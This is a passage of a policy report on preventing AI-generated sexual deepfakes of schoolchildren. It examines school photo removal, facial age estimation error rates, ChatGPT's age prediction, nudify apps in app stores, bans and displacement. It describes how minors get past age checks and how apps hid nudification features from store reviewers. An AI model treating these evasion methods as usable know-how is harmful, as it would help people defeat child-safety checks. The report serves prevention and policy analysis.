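Schools publish photos of pupils who may never have posted any, and some schools have begun to remove them. In September 2026, Highfield School in Hampshire took identifiable photos of children off its website and social media, according to Alton Herald's *Liphook school removes children's photos over online safety fears* (2026). It is also changing how it photographs pupils so that nobody can identify them online.

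Many other schools may remove identifiable photos of pupils. Aidos Protects' *In Plain Sight* (2026) presents a survey of 500 UK headteachers, carried out by the research company Censuswide between 5 and 11 June. Of these, 54% were considering removing identifiable photos altogether, although 94% said photography mattered to their school's culture, identity and reputation. Aidos, which sponsored the survey, sells software that alters pupils' faces in school photos to make them unrecognisable. It has a commercial interest in headteachers being worried about their photos but reluctant to give them up.

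In the survey, 49% of the headteachers said their school had experienced "pupil image misuse, manipulation or an extortion attempt". This doesn't show how many schools have had a sexual deepfake, because "misuse" could include reposting a sports-day picture without permission. The published figure also doesn't separate incidents caused by pupils from those caused by outside criminals, or AI from older methods.

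Blackmail is the clearest reason for removing the photos. *Two in five heads deal with manipulated pupil images* (Lucas, 2026) describes a case reported by the IWF in which somebody took pictures from a secondary school's website, turned them into CSAM with AI and sent them to the school with a ransom demand. A UK working group on online harms has recommended that all schools take identifiable pictures of pupils off their websites. In June, a law firm had already reported a "significant spike" in schools worried about such threats (Lucas, 2026, *More schools fear blackmail over pupil images posted online*).

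Taking down a school's online photo gallery would probably do much less to prevent abuse between pupils than to prevent blackmail by strangers, though no study appears to have measured either effect. A stranger depends on photos he can find online, so removing the gallery could take away his easiest source. A classmate has many other sources. The Issaquah boy used pictures from Instagram as well as from school events.

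This shifts the burden onto the children even though the school does the work, because they lose their place in the school's public record when other people might abuse their pictures. Face alteration keeps the photo but is designed to make the child unrecognisable. A girl who wins the science prize then appears on the school website with a face that isn't hers, and her grandparents may not recognise her.

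A school that does act should apply the same rule to everyone. If it only lets worried pupils opt out, the girls who already fear these images will be missing from the team photo, and their absence may prompt questions they don't want to answer. Photographing the whole team from behind or at a distance avoids this and still shows what the pupils did.

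## Does checking the user's age prevent abuse?

Age checks can prevent some abuse between minors, because the person making the abusive image is also a minor, and a product can give minors a more limited image editor. No published study appears to have measured how much abuse this prevents. The evidence is indirect, covering how often the checks misjudge people's ages and what users do when a site starts checking their age.

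### How the methods work and fail

Asking users to type their birthday stops only those who tell the truth. In Thorn's 2025 survey of 1,003 American minors, 47% had got past an age limit, and 63% of those (about 30% of everyone surveyed) had misstated their age. Others had somebody older help make the account (19%), used a shared account (16%) or used another person's details, such as an email address or phone number (14%). Some of these methods would also get past a stronger check, because an adult can pass it on the child's behalf.

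Software can infer users' ages from their behaviour, such as the times of day they are active and the subjects they raise, so most users don't have to do anything. But the software has little data on new accounts, and it could mistake a teacher who asks about algebra homework for a pupil.

Facial age estimation uses a model trained on faces of known ages to estimate how old a person looks in a selfie. The product then compares the estimate with a threshold age. Unlike face recognition, this doesn't need to identify the person. The estimate is often wrong by a few years.

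An identity document gives an exact date of birth, but it may be forged or belong to someone else. Services can reduce the use of borrowed documents by comparing the photo on the document with a live selfie. Many 14-year-olds have no photo identity document, so this method is better at proving that a user is an adult than at telling younger children from older ones.

Parental confirmation relies on an adult to state the child's age or link the child's account to their own. It works only if that adult is the parent, tells the truth and makes the effort. Some of the older people who helped children in Thorn's survey may have been the children's parents.

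A phone or app store can also store the user's age and pass an age band to each app, so the user doesn't have to prove it repeatedly. But one false birthday then gives every app the wrong age, and a shared family tablet may report a parent's age. The age band may also not reach a website opened in a browser, which is how the Issaquah boy used his tool. A store that has the user's age must still withhold unsuitable apps, and researchers have tested whether stores do this by using a 13-year-old's account.

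Services can combine methods, for example by inferring age first and asking for a selfie or document only in doubtful cases. Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial assessed both individual methods and such combinations. According to the Australian Department of Infrastructure, an independent provider, the Age Check Certification Scheme, ran the trial.

### How accurate is facial age estimation?

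The US standards institute NIST publishes detailed error rates for software that estimates age from faces. For *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) tested companies' algorithms on official photos of people whose ages were known. The August 2025 update covers 33 algorithms. On photos taken in immigration offices, the average error for people aged 18 to 24 ranged from 2.2 years for the best algorithm to 5.9 for the worst.

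Errors this large make a cutoff of 18 impractical for keeping out minors. If the software overestimated ages as often as it underestimated them, someone a day short of 18 would pass about half the time. Services can therefore set a higher cutoff, such as 25, and ask anyone who appears younger for another proof of age, as shops that sell alcohol often do.

Even when users had to be estimated as at least 25 to pass, the algorithms let through between 1.9% and 52% of 17-year-olds, and between 0.1% and 25% of 14-year-olds. A law or company policy that requires only "facial age estimation" could therefore be met by an algorithm that blocks nearly all 17-year-olds or by one that lets through about half of them.

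The table shows the effect of raising the mark from 25 to 28, using Hanaoka and colleagues' results for the newest algorithm from the British company Yoti in that update.

| Of every 1,000 people in each group | Pass mark 25 | Pass mark 28 |
|---|---|---|
| 14-year-olds let through | 10 | 2 |
| 17-year-olds let through | 67 | 19 |
| 18-year-olds asked for more proof | 913 | 976 |
| Adults aged 18 to 71 asked for more proof | 92 | 152 |

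The higher mark stops another 48 of every 1,000 17-year-olds but challenges another 60 of every 1,000 adults. A service with nine adults for every 17-year-old would challenge about 11 more adults for each additional 17-year-old it stopped. The adult average gives every year of age the same weight, so a service whose adult users are mostly young would challenge a much larger share of them.

Almost all 18-year-olds have to provide more proof at either threshold, so for pupils in their last year of school, the selfie is little more than an extra step before the document check.

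When the pass mark was an estimated age of 25, 30 of the 33 algorithms let through a larger share of girls aged 14 to 17 than of boys the same age. Yoti's let through 5.6% of the girls and 0.8% of the boys. This error may do relatively little damage when the software is used to check users, since the known makers in the school cases are nearly all boys. It would do more damage if a generator used the same software to detect depicted minors, because most of the children depicted in those cases are girls, and the software would mistake girls for adults more often than boys. This is another reason to ask about consent before age.

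**Errors by origin and skin tone.** NIST uses region of birth as a proxy for ethnicity and doesn't try to measure skin tone. Yoti's algorithm judged about 12% of 17-year-old girls born in East Asia to be 25 or older, compared with 11% of those born in East Africa and 5% of those born in Eastern Europe. For boys from the same three regions, the figures were between 0.6% and 2%. Some of the samples were small, so differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance. The size and direction of the gaps also vary between algorithms, so a company would need to test the one it plans to use on people like its own users.

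The Australian trial's final report found no significant evidence that error rates differed systematically by skin tone. The Guardian analysed the trial's data and disputed this, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis*. The Guardian found the software less accurate for people with Indigenous or south-east Asian backgrounds, so young people from these groups were more likely to pass as older than the limit. Both findings can be true, because people with similar skin tones can have different backgrounds, and the average error rate for a skin tone can hide a higher rate for one background.

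Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part D* concludes that age estimation can work effectively in Australia and suits decisions with a single threshold. However, the trial's final report acknowledges problems at the 13-plus threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance tech trial highlights providers for verification, estimation*. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Age Assurance Data Access Study* found that the tools still perform poorly within narrow age bands and show bias by gender, skin tone and ethnicity, partly because developers lack good, representative photos of children. Collecting more of these photos would help, but it raises ethical problems.

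Accuracy is improving. By May 2026, the lowest error rate in NIST's test with a pass mark of 25 was 1.7%, give or take one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. But a low average error doesn't guarantee good results near the threshold. In February, an algorithm from the company ROC had the lowest average error for several groups, yet ranked only 25th for avoiding wrongful passes in the test for ages 17 to 22, Biometric Update reports.

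Age estimation may be less accurate in real use than in NIST's tests. Yoti's average error for young adults was 3.3 years on immigration-office photos and 4.3 years on webcam photos taken at the border. A selfie taken in a bedroom at night is probably more like the webcam photos. Hanaoka and colleagues also didn't test make-up, disguises or attempts to deceive the camera.

### Age prediction in ChatGPT and other products

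OpenAI began introducing age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the software bases its prediction on how long an account has existed, when and how it is used, and the user's stated age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics of conversation. If the software predicts that a user is under 18, ChatGPT switches on its teenage settings, even if the user entered an adult's birthday. An adult can reverse this by giving a selfie or identity document to Persona, an outside company.

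OpenAI says it defaults to the safer settings when it is unsure of a user's age. Even so, its system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, according to an early 2026 Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Decoder. ChatGPT then had about 100 million weekly users under 18, so the system would have misclassified around 12 million of them. The rate may have changed since.

*ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes a more recent test, in which Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute registered test accounts as adults and used them over many days. None of the accounts moved to the teenage settings, even when the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. This result can't be turned into an error rate, because test accounts lack the months of history that a real teenager's account would have. It is still discouraging, because a direct statement of age is about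 the clearest evidence that such a system could receive.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that adults also complained that ChatGPT had put them in teenage mode. When YouTube expanded its age system in the United States, it too restricted some adults and made them go through extra verification, according to the OECD's *YouTube's AI Age Verification System Falsely Restricts Adult Users* (2025). Snap's age estimation also relies on behaviour, according to a correction to Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part A*. Character.AI mistakenly treated the Canadian boy as an adult.

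Reducing one kind of error can increase the other. By September 2026, ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. Suppose 900 million were adults and 100 million were minors, and the system correctly recognised 88% of the minors but also put 5% of the adults in teenage mode. Teenage mode would then apply to 88 million minors and 45 million adults, so about a third of the people in it would be adults. The 5% is invented, but the example shows why a company might demand strong evidence before it puts an account in teenage mode, and so miss more minors.

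The share of minors mistaken for adults understates the risk of image abuse, because a group of friends needs only one unrestricted account. In the composite incident, the boy shared the picture with six friends. If ChatGPT had a 12% chance of treating each of the seven as an adult, there would be a 59% chance (1 − 0.88⁷) that at least one of them had an unrestricted account. This assumes that the errors are independent, which they may not be. It also leaves out older siblings' accounts, which the group might be able to use.

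### What teenage settings change

ChatGPT's teenage settings give extra protection against graphic violence, risky viral challenges, sexual or romantic roleplay, and content that promotes extreme dieting. OpenAI does not list limits on editing photos of other people among the main protections, although its rules forbid sexual deepfakes for all users. The introduction for new teenage users includes a screen headed "Create images worth sharing", according to the Youth AI Safety Institute. ChatGPT does show teenagers a reminder before some image uploads.

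These settings mostly protect the teenager who is using ChatGPT. Showing a boy less graphic violence, for example, does not protect a girl whose photo he uploads.

According to OpenAI, parents who have linked their account to their child's can manage access to image generation. Turning it off would prevent abusive edits in that account. But this only works in families that set up the link, and it would also stop a 13-year-old from illustrating her history project. To avoid that, parents would need a separate option that turns off only realistic edits of other people.

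Jiao and colleagues recommend that products limit photo editing and turn off voice cloning by default for minors. Turning off voice cloning could prevent some fake confessions and prank calls, which image filters cannot detect. Both defaults are good uses of age assurance because they reduce the harm minors can do to others without excluding them from the product.

### What happens after a country or state requires checks?

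In the UK, sites that allow pornography have had to use effective age checks since 25 July 2025. Some people responded by installing a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country. *Online Nation 2025*, a report by the regulator Ofcom, gives the number of daily VPN app users as about 650,000 before the rules took effect, more than 1.4 million in mid-August and around 900,000 in November. Much of the surge was temporary, but use remained almost 40% higher than before. These figures don't show how many users were minors. Many were probably adults who didn't want to show a pornography site their face or passport.

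Evidence from the United States suggests that people also moved to sites without checks. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), Lang and colleagues compared Google searches in states that had passed age-check laws for pornography with those in a weighted combination of other states. Searches for the largest site that complied fell 51%. Searches for the largest site that didn't comply rose 48%, and searches for VPNs rose 24%.

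The first two percentages don't cancel out, because the sites started with different numbers of searches. The data also measure searches rather than visits, and include people of all ages. Still, the study is fairly strong evidence that an age rule sends some users to operators that ignore it. The same could happen with image generators if a mainstream product restricts minors while a nudify site remains easy to find through search. That site would also have fewer filters, so the relative harm of a displaced act could easily be above 1.

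There is less evidence on minors. A 13-year-old who only wanted to see what a tool could do may be less willing than an adult to install a VPN or look for another site. But the minors who get past age limits seem to be more exposed to sexual harm. In Thorn's survey, 41% of minors who had got past age limits had had an online sexual interaction, compared with 13% of other minors. A quarter had been shown a nude image of someone else without that person's consent, compared with 6% of the others.

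Thorn doesn't claim that getting past an age limit causes these experiences. Teenagers who take more risks may be more likely both to get past a limit and to have these experiences, and older children have had more time for both. Age is unlikely to explain much of the difference, though, because 50% of teenagers and 43% of preteens had got past a limit. Whatever the cause, the children who most need teenage settings may be especially likely to have an account without them.

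Since December 2025, Australia has required certain social media platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from having accounts. In January 2026, Meta announced that it had blocked about 550,000 accounts there. This shows that a large platform can find many underage accounts when the law requires it to, but the number doesn't measure how many children stayed off the platforms, since one child can have several accounts and can open another with a false age.

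An account ban mainly affects where pupils find tools for image abuse and where they share the pictures. If fewer 14-year-olds use a platform, fewer could see its advertisements for nudify apps. A ban could also move the sharing to private messages, and a girl without an account may find it harder to see or report a picture that an older pupil has posted of her.

### What an age check cannot do

Many pupils turn 18 while they are still at school with 14-year-olds, and can then pass an age check. ChatGPT removes its teenage settings when a verified date of birth shows that a user has turned 18, so a limit on editing classmates' photos would end on that birthday unless it also applied to adults.

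Making a nude image of a real person without their consent is no more acceptable for an adult than for a teenager, so the consent rule should apply to users of every age. An age limit could also wrongly suggest that sexual deepfakes are a kind of adult entertainment that teenagers have to wait for.

In November 2025, the UK regulator Ofcom fined the operator of a nudify site £50,000 for failing to have proper age checks. The fine may discourage other operators from serving children directly. But a site that verified every customer's age perfectly would have met that duty and could still have made a fake nude of a 15-year-old from a photo that an adult uploaded.

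Age rules can also make it harder for children to ask for help. Thorn warns that children below a platform's minimum age may avoid reporting harm because they fear losing access, getting into trouble or being blamed for being there. A 12-year-old who finds a fake nude of herself might not report it for fear of losing her account.

Platforms can reduce this problem by promising that a report won't lead to an age check or closure of the reporter's account. They should also show help for minors to everyone who reports an intimate image, since their records will list many children as adults. Where the user's age is known, the product can adjust the help, because adults and children need different information. When it refuses a 13-year-old's request for an intimate image of someone, it could explain in plain language how the picture would hurt that person, and tell the child where to get advice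 if friends are pressing him to make one.

### Privacy

Age assurance affects every user, including the great majority who never make an abusive picture. A face scan or passport copy is also much more sensitive than a birthday. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that attackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a contractor that handled appeals over age. A company could store less, but Biometric Update reports that the Australian trial found some providers were instead building tools that would let regulators, police or coroners retrace how a person had verified their age.

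Inferring age from behaviour avoids asking for documents, but it requires software to profile people's habits and conversations. Where the option is available, an adult who dislikes this can stop OpenAI's predictions by verifying their age with Persona, which means handing over a selfie or an identity document.

A service can learn that somebody is old enough without learning who they are. Facial age estimation can work without storing the photo. Persona deletes selfies and documents within seven days and sends OpenAI only a date of birth or an age prediction. In some systems that reveal even less, a separate provider checks the person's age once and issues a digital token that confirms only that they are over 18. The website verifies that the token is genuine and never sees a name, face or birthday. The Age Assurance Technology Trial describes one-time and reusable tokens from Yoti and encrypted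 tokens from One Click Group that are tied to a particular device.

Tokens address much of the objection, but a provider still has to carry out the original check, and users have to trust it to delete the evidence. Better privacy can also make sharing easier. A website that can check only whether a token is valid may not detect that one 18-year-old's token is unlocking accounts for many of his teammates. Tying the token to a phone prevents most of this sharing, but a friend can still borrow the phone.

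A generator could reduce the number of age checks by giving every new account the restricted editor. Only adults who wanted to make realistic edits of other people would have to prove their age, and the ban on sexualised edits without consent would still apply to them. This would inconvenience some adults, such as those who want to restore a photo of their grandparents. But people who never use the feature wouldn't have to submit documents, and a 14-year-old couldn't unlock it by entering a false birthday.

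## Does cutting off access to nudify apps work?

Cutting off access to nudify apps probably prevents some abuse by teenagers who use whatever tool is easiest to find, but no published study appears to have measured how much. App stores and advertising platforms have removed many of these tools, but researchers keep finding more. The most direct evidence on whether users move to other tools or sites comes from adult pornography forums, where activity did not fall after US lawmakers passed a bill against sexual deepfakes and a major deepfake site closed.

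### How the tools reach teenagers and stay online

Some nudify services depend heavily on advertising. 404 Media's *Instagram Ads Send This Nudify Site 90 Percent of Its Traffic* describes an operator that kept buying ads through new Facebook pages after Meta, which owns Instagram, removed earlier ones.

Meta could catch many of these ads by checking them against past reports. According to Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, at least 5,909 of the ads promoted websites or publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta. A blocklist would have stopped about half of the sample, at least until the operators changed names. Advertising agencies could also help. The Next Web (2026) reports that 43 Facebook pages linked to one Chinese firm ran more than 7,600 ads for apps built to make non-consensual images of women. The firm then said it would suspend new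 applications for such ads.

Some ads for nudify apps appear to lead to scams that never deliver a picture, according to Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers*.

People can also find nudify apps through search engines. Ding and colleagues cite an audit in which the most obvious search terms led to a nudify service within the first 20 results on Google, Yahoo and Bing. Forty-seven US attorneys general asked the companies behind these search engines in 2025 to steer users away from such services and show warnings.

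A teenager can also use a messaging bot without installing an app. The bot is an automated account that receives a photo in a chat and sends back an altered version. People share links to bots and websites with each other, as they did in Almendralejo, and some services run referral schemes. The researcher Chad Steel told Bloomberg, in an article carried by the Daily Herald, that many teenagers already know how to reach the tools through messaging apps or directly on the web.

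Well-known companies also help keep nudify websites running. For *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, Mantzarlis (2025) and the researcher Santiago Lakatos examined 85 of these sites. Amazon and Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 53 let users sign in with a Google account. Some sites took card payments through companies such as PayPal and Coinbase, directly or through an intermediary.

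If Google withdrew its sign-in button, customers would face only the small obstacle of registering with an email address. Losing a host can be much more serious. Ding and colleagues report that one of the best-known deepfake sites shut down in May 2025 after a service provider permanently cut it off and the site lost data.

The suppliers of the AI models are harder to pressure because outsiders don't know who they are. Ding and colleagues note that operators of nudify apps say they use generative AI but don't name the model.

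### What a 13-year-old's account can download

*How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026), published in October by the US technology watchdog Tech Transparency Project, describes a test of the two main app stores. The group created four accounts for an invented 13-year-old boy, two with Apple and two with Google. One account in each pair had parental controls, which limited the boy to apps rated for his age and required a parent to approve every download and purchase. Neither company suggested these controls during account setup.

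The researchers searched for 14 terms, ranging from explicit words for undressing to ordinary phrases about photo editing. They downloaded the first 15 apps for each search, including sponsored results, and tried to make sexual images from AI-generated photos of women. Both stores blocked four of the explicit terms, and Apple blocked a fifth.

The remaining searches still led to 135 apps that could undress people or put them into sexual videos. The four accounts had at most 570 search results between them, so at least 23% led to such an app. Each account could download dozens of these apps, with or without parental controls, and both stores showed the boy advertisements for more.

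The test doesn't show whether a real parent would have approved the downloads, because the researchers presumably controlled the parent accounts and approved the requests themselves. But the age filter clearly failed, so a parent could have received a request for an ordinary-looking photo app rated suitable for a 13-year-old. The test also used pictures of adults, so it doesn't show whether the apps would have refused a photo of a girl who looked 14.

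The 135 apps have had 5.5 billion downloads and earned 3.9 billion dollars. These are all-time worldwide totals for any purpose, and many of the apps have uses other than nudification. The apps that the Tech Transparency Project found in an earlier 2026 investigation had only 483 million downloads. Nudification is unlikely to have grown elevenfold within months, so the later list probably includes some very popular general-purpose apps. The 3.9 billion dollars is the apps' revenue, of which Apple and Google take a share, although *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) describes the full amount as the two companies' revenue.

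Apps that Apple and Google had removed from their stores still worked on the test phones. Removal therefore stops new downloads but doesn't stop anyone who already has the app from using it. Apple and Google also develop the phones' operating systems, so they could plausibly stop a banned app from opening, or at least end its subscriptions.

### Age ratings and hidden features

Apple and Google base their app stores' age ratings on what developers tell them about their own apps. If a developer doesn't mention that an app can undress people, the app may get a low rating, and parental controls rely on that rating. Some of the apps in a January 2026 investigation had an Apple rating of 4+ or 9+, according to Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps*. A safer default would be to treat any app that realistically edits photos of people as adult-only until the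 store has tested the app's safeguards, though this would temporarily keep teenagers from some harmless apps.

Testing an app once isn't enough, because its developer can change it afterwards. *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026) summarises research by the non-profit AI Forensics that WIRED covered in November. One app offered hairstyles and outfits when the researchers installed it from its normal store page, but people who arrived through an advertisement on Meta's platforms could see a different interface that made sexual images. Another app looked like a tool for pet portraits.

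AI Forensics linked 444 app records to the same network. On 11 September, 27 of these apps were still on Google Play and 21 were in Apple's store. Apple said the apps had followed its rules when it reviewed them and that the developers had later replaced the web content the apps loaded. It removed 19 apps after WIRED gave it the web domains involved. Google had already removed most of the apps on its store. Meta said it had acted against 11,600 advertising accounts and other assets and stopped 209 apps from advertising.

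Apple's reviewers saw an app that looked harmless, but Meta had the advertisements that revealed its real purpose. An operator can hide a feature from reviewers, but it has to tell potential customers about it. If advertising platforms sent app stores every ad for a listed app, software could flag a pet-portrait app advertised with pictures of undressed women.

Apple tightened its rules on 16 October, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it for comment. The new rules ban apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" and strengthen the rule against "hidden, dormant, or undocumented features". Google said it had suspended apps that broke its rules and restricted related search terms. Sherman, who works for a campaign group, argues that Apple's existing policies already prohibited these apps. That is largely true, since the Tech Transparency Project reports that Apple already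 barred "overtly sexual or pornographic material". The new wording will matter only if Apple tests apps after approving them.

### Ordinary apps without safeguards

Many apps can make sexual deepfakes without hiding anything. For *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) searched the two app stores for face-swapping tools, found 420 apps and were able to test 155. They tried to put the face of a clothed, AI-generated person onto a nude body, using four pairs of pictures for each app.

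| Result | Apple | Google | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made all four nude pictures | 68 | 41 | 109 |
| Made some of them | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Refused all four | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Apps tested | 85 | 70 | 155 |

None of the 155 store descriptions mentioned making nudes. An app's popularity, description and terms of service did not predict whether it had a filter, so a store has to test the app to find out. Four attempts per app is little work for a company that takes a share of the sales.

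Apps in Google's store did better, possibly because Google already required apps with generative AI to block prohibited content and Apple had no equivalent rule, though the stores may differ in other ways. But 41 of the 70 Google apps still failed completely, so a rule without regular testing evidently leaves many unsafe apps in place.

App stores can't simply ban the techniques behind nudify apps. Inpainting is now standard in photo editors, as *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) points out, and people use it for many harmless edits. Requiring a nudity filter would still allow those edits.

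In July 2026, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent letters demanding that Apple remove eight nudify apps and Google five. The apps' advertising mostly presented them as face-swapping tools. TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting from AI nudify* reports that the letters accused the companies of aiding and abetting the sale of illegal deepfakes by hosting the apps and processing their payments. If the companies did not explain within 28 days how they would comply, they could face penalties of at least $25,000 per violation.

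Google removed all five apps. Apple removed three and told four other developers to fix violations or face removal. Three months later, the Tech Transparency Project found 135 apps. In his letters, Chiu also demanded recurring reviews to catch replacements. Those reviews would probably achieve more than removing the 13 apps he named.

### Bans on the tools

Minnesota's ban on nudification tools took effect on 1 August 2026. According to *New Minnesota law bans AI ‘nudification’ apps* (Sunil, 2026), it covers tools that need minimal effort from the user to expose a recognisable person's intimate parts, defined to include the inner thigh, buttocks and breast. Victims can sue, and civil penalties can reach $500,000 for each image and each time someone accesses it.

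xAI, the company behind Grok, has sued to overturn the law. It argues that the ban is too broad and would catch satire, such as pictures of Trump administration officials in bathing suits or of two politicians dressed as sumo wrestlers. A judge refused to suspend the law at the last minute because xAI had waited nearly three months to ask. That decision did not settle the free-speech question.

Daffalla and colleagues explain that explicit images made with the consent of the people shown remain legal in the United States. Banning software that can make them, or even requiring filters, could therefore violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

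One reply is that the law restricts an automated service and leaves satirists free to draw or manually edit the same picture. The case for a ban is also stronger when the images show children, because sexual images of real minors are already illegal. The law's breadth helps protect minors, since a definition that includes the inner thigh can cover a fake bikini picture of a 15-year-old, which the EU's ban may not. The same definition covers the pictures of officials in bathing suits, but an exception for non-nude pictures of public officials would resolve most of xAI's examples with little loss of protection for schoolchildren.

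Other laws differ in how they identify a forbidden tool. Ding and colleagues compare Tennessee's law, which targets technology designed to make this material, with Arkansas's. In Arkansas, the attorney general can sue the provider of a generator if someone has used it to make the material and the provider lacked reasonable safeguards. Tennessee's approach can reach a nudify app before anyone has used it, but it would be hard to apply to a face-swapping app that never mentions nudity. The Arkansas law can cover such an app, as can the EU's ban. In December 2025, the UK government announced plans to outlaw creating or supplying nudification tools.

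Enforcement is difficult when the developer is abroad. Only three of the 70 apps that Daffalla and colleagues tested from Google's store had US developers. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* that researchers traced the disguised apps to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong. Apple and Google are much easier to reach, but Daffalla and colleagues conclude that US law largely shields the two companies from liability for what users make with the apps, and the federal 48-hour removal rule doesn't apply to app stores.

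### Does the abuse move elsewhere?

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied three forums before and after two events in spring 2025. The US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April, and a large deepfake site closed a week later. To estimate how many posts each deepfake-related section would have had without these events, the researchers combined other pornographic sections of the same forum into a "synthetic control", weighted to match the deepfake section's earlier activity.

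| Forum section | Weekly posts compared with the estimate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Forum A, deepfakes | +737 | Yes |
| Forum B, AI-generated | +103 | Yes |
| Forum B, fakes | +17 | No |
| Forum B, celebrities | −65 | No |
| Image board, requests | +3,294 | Borderline |

The image board's result is borderline because the researchers had only ten sections to compare, so the test could not produce a p-value below 0.10.

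Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events mainly moved activity between platforms. Their data are good evidence that activity on these forums did not collapse, but weaker evidence that the events caused the increases. Generative tools were also improving in 2025, which would have increased deepfake posts without affecting most other kinds of pornography. On Forum A, the rise began in mid-March, before either event.

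Growth on three forums also can't show whether the total rose, because some users of the closed site would have moved there. But those users are unlikely to account for all of the growth. The closed site had about 49,000 posts over roughly seven years, or around 130 a week. Forum A alone gained more than five times that number.

The study ended in September 2025, months before platforms had to comply with the new removal rule. It also tested the closure of one site and a law against publishing deepfakes, while the tools for making them remained available.

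Evidence from other closures is mixed. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite research that found that after two large US sites for sex advertisements stopped operating in 2018, advertisements on offshore sites and visits to those sites rose within months. Police seizures of websites that sell cyberattacks had a clearer effect on traffic. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu et al., 2025) found that over half of the sites seized in the first wave returned, typically within a day, but lost 80% to 90% of their visitors. The overall number of attacks fell for only about six weeks.

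A nudify service that returns under a new address would presumably lose visitors, but it could buy advertisements to attract more. Closing sites should therefore work better if advertising platforms and search engines block the new addresses at the same time.

Displacement is far from inevitable in crime prevention generally. In 2009, Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit, such as better locks or lighting. They found displacement in 26% of the observations and the opposite effect, a fall in crime beyond the measure's target, in 27%. But these evaluations mostly concerned physical places, and switching websites is easier than finding another place to burgle.

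### Would a curious 14-year-old look for another tool?

Adults who regularly post on deepfake forums already have a community and know where to find the tools, but a 14-year-old who taps on an advertisement out of curiosity may not. He might never have looked for the app if he hadn't seen the advertisement. The site that got 90% of its traffic from Instagram evidently relied on people who were not already regular visitors.

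Payment controls could also affect teenagers more than adults. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro describe a model-sharing site that turned to cryptocurrency after losing its card processor. Many adults could pay that way, but a boy who normally pays through an app store might not know how. However, 48 of the 109 apps that made every nude picture in the face-swap tests did not require payment, so blocking purchases would not affect them.

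Friends can undo much of this protection by sharing a working link or by showing others how to make the images, as the Issaquah boy reportedly did.

Apple and Google could measure part of this displacement. After removing an app, they could count how many of its teenage users installed a similar one within a month, and compare that with the figure for teenage users of an app that had not yet been removed. The comparison would miss teenagers who switched to websites or bots, but it would still be more relevant to schools than the forum data.

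Some people who lose access to a nudify app could do something much worse instead. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied an image board where people post photos and ask strangers to make sexual deepfakes from them. In 41 days they identified 24,105 of these deepfake images and videos, 55.8% of which showed people who were not celebrities. A boy who turned to this board would give a classmate's photo to strangers, who could publish the result and keep using her picture.

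Probably few teenagers would go that far. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in ten did and each caused five times the original harm. By the displacement formula, removing the app would still halve the harm from the blocked attempts.

### Models that nobody can withdraw

Some developers publish their models for anyone to download. Cui and colleagues used commercial detection software to estimate which models had produced the material on the image board. One family of these downloadable models accounted for over 40% of the images, and another for about two thirds of the videos. A small group of active producers made much of the material for other users and taught newcomers.

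Someone who runs a nudify model at home doesn't need an app store, an advertisement or a payment company, and no remote server checks the photo. The main obstacles are equipment and skill. Cui and colleagues note that video models need about three times as much graphics memory as a typical image model, more than many users' computers have. A teenager with a good gaming computer can run an image model, and shared tutorials reduce the skill required.

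Most young people who make sexual deepfakes will probably keep using apps and websites, but downloadable models make it easier to replace the services that close. A new operator can run a free model on rented servers and sell access to it without developing any AI. Model-sharing sites can remove versions made for sexual deepfakes, though users may upload them elsewhere. The original developer has the most control before release, because releasing a safer version later does not change the copies people already have.

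## What do trials of cyberbullying programmes teach product designers?

School programmes reduce cyberbullying a little on average, so teenagers' online behaviour can change without blocking any tools. The programmes seem to work partly by changing how a bully's audience reacts, and product designers can use some of the same methods. But researchers tested most of these programmes before nudify apps reached schools, and no published trial appears to have measured whether a programme stops pupils from making sexual deepfakes.

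### How much do the programmes help?

*Are cyberbullying intervention and prevention programs effective?* (Gaffney, Farrington and colleagues, 2019), one of two large reviews that roughly agree, covered 24 publications, 15 of which used randomised trials. The programmes reduced cyberbullying of others by an estimated 10% to 15% and the number of victims by about 14%. The randomised trials showed larger effects than the weaker designs, so poor methods are less likely to explain the benefit.

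*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Interventions to Decrease Cyberbullying Perpetration* (Polanin, Espelage and Grotpeter, 2020) combined 44 studies of programmes' effects on cyberbullying others and 39 of their effects on being cyberbullied. It measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual pupils' scores vary). Negative values mean less bullying. The effect was −0.19 for cyberbullying others (95% confidence interval −0.28 to −0.09) and −0.13 for being cyberbullied (−0.21 to −0.05). Researchers usually call an effect of about 0.2 small.

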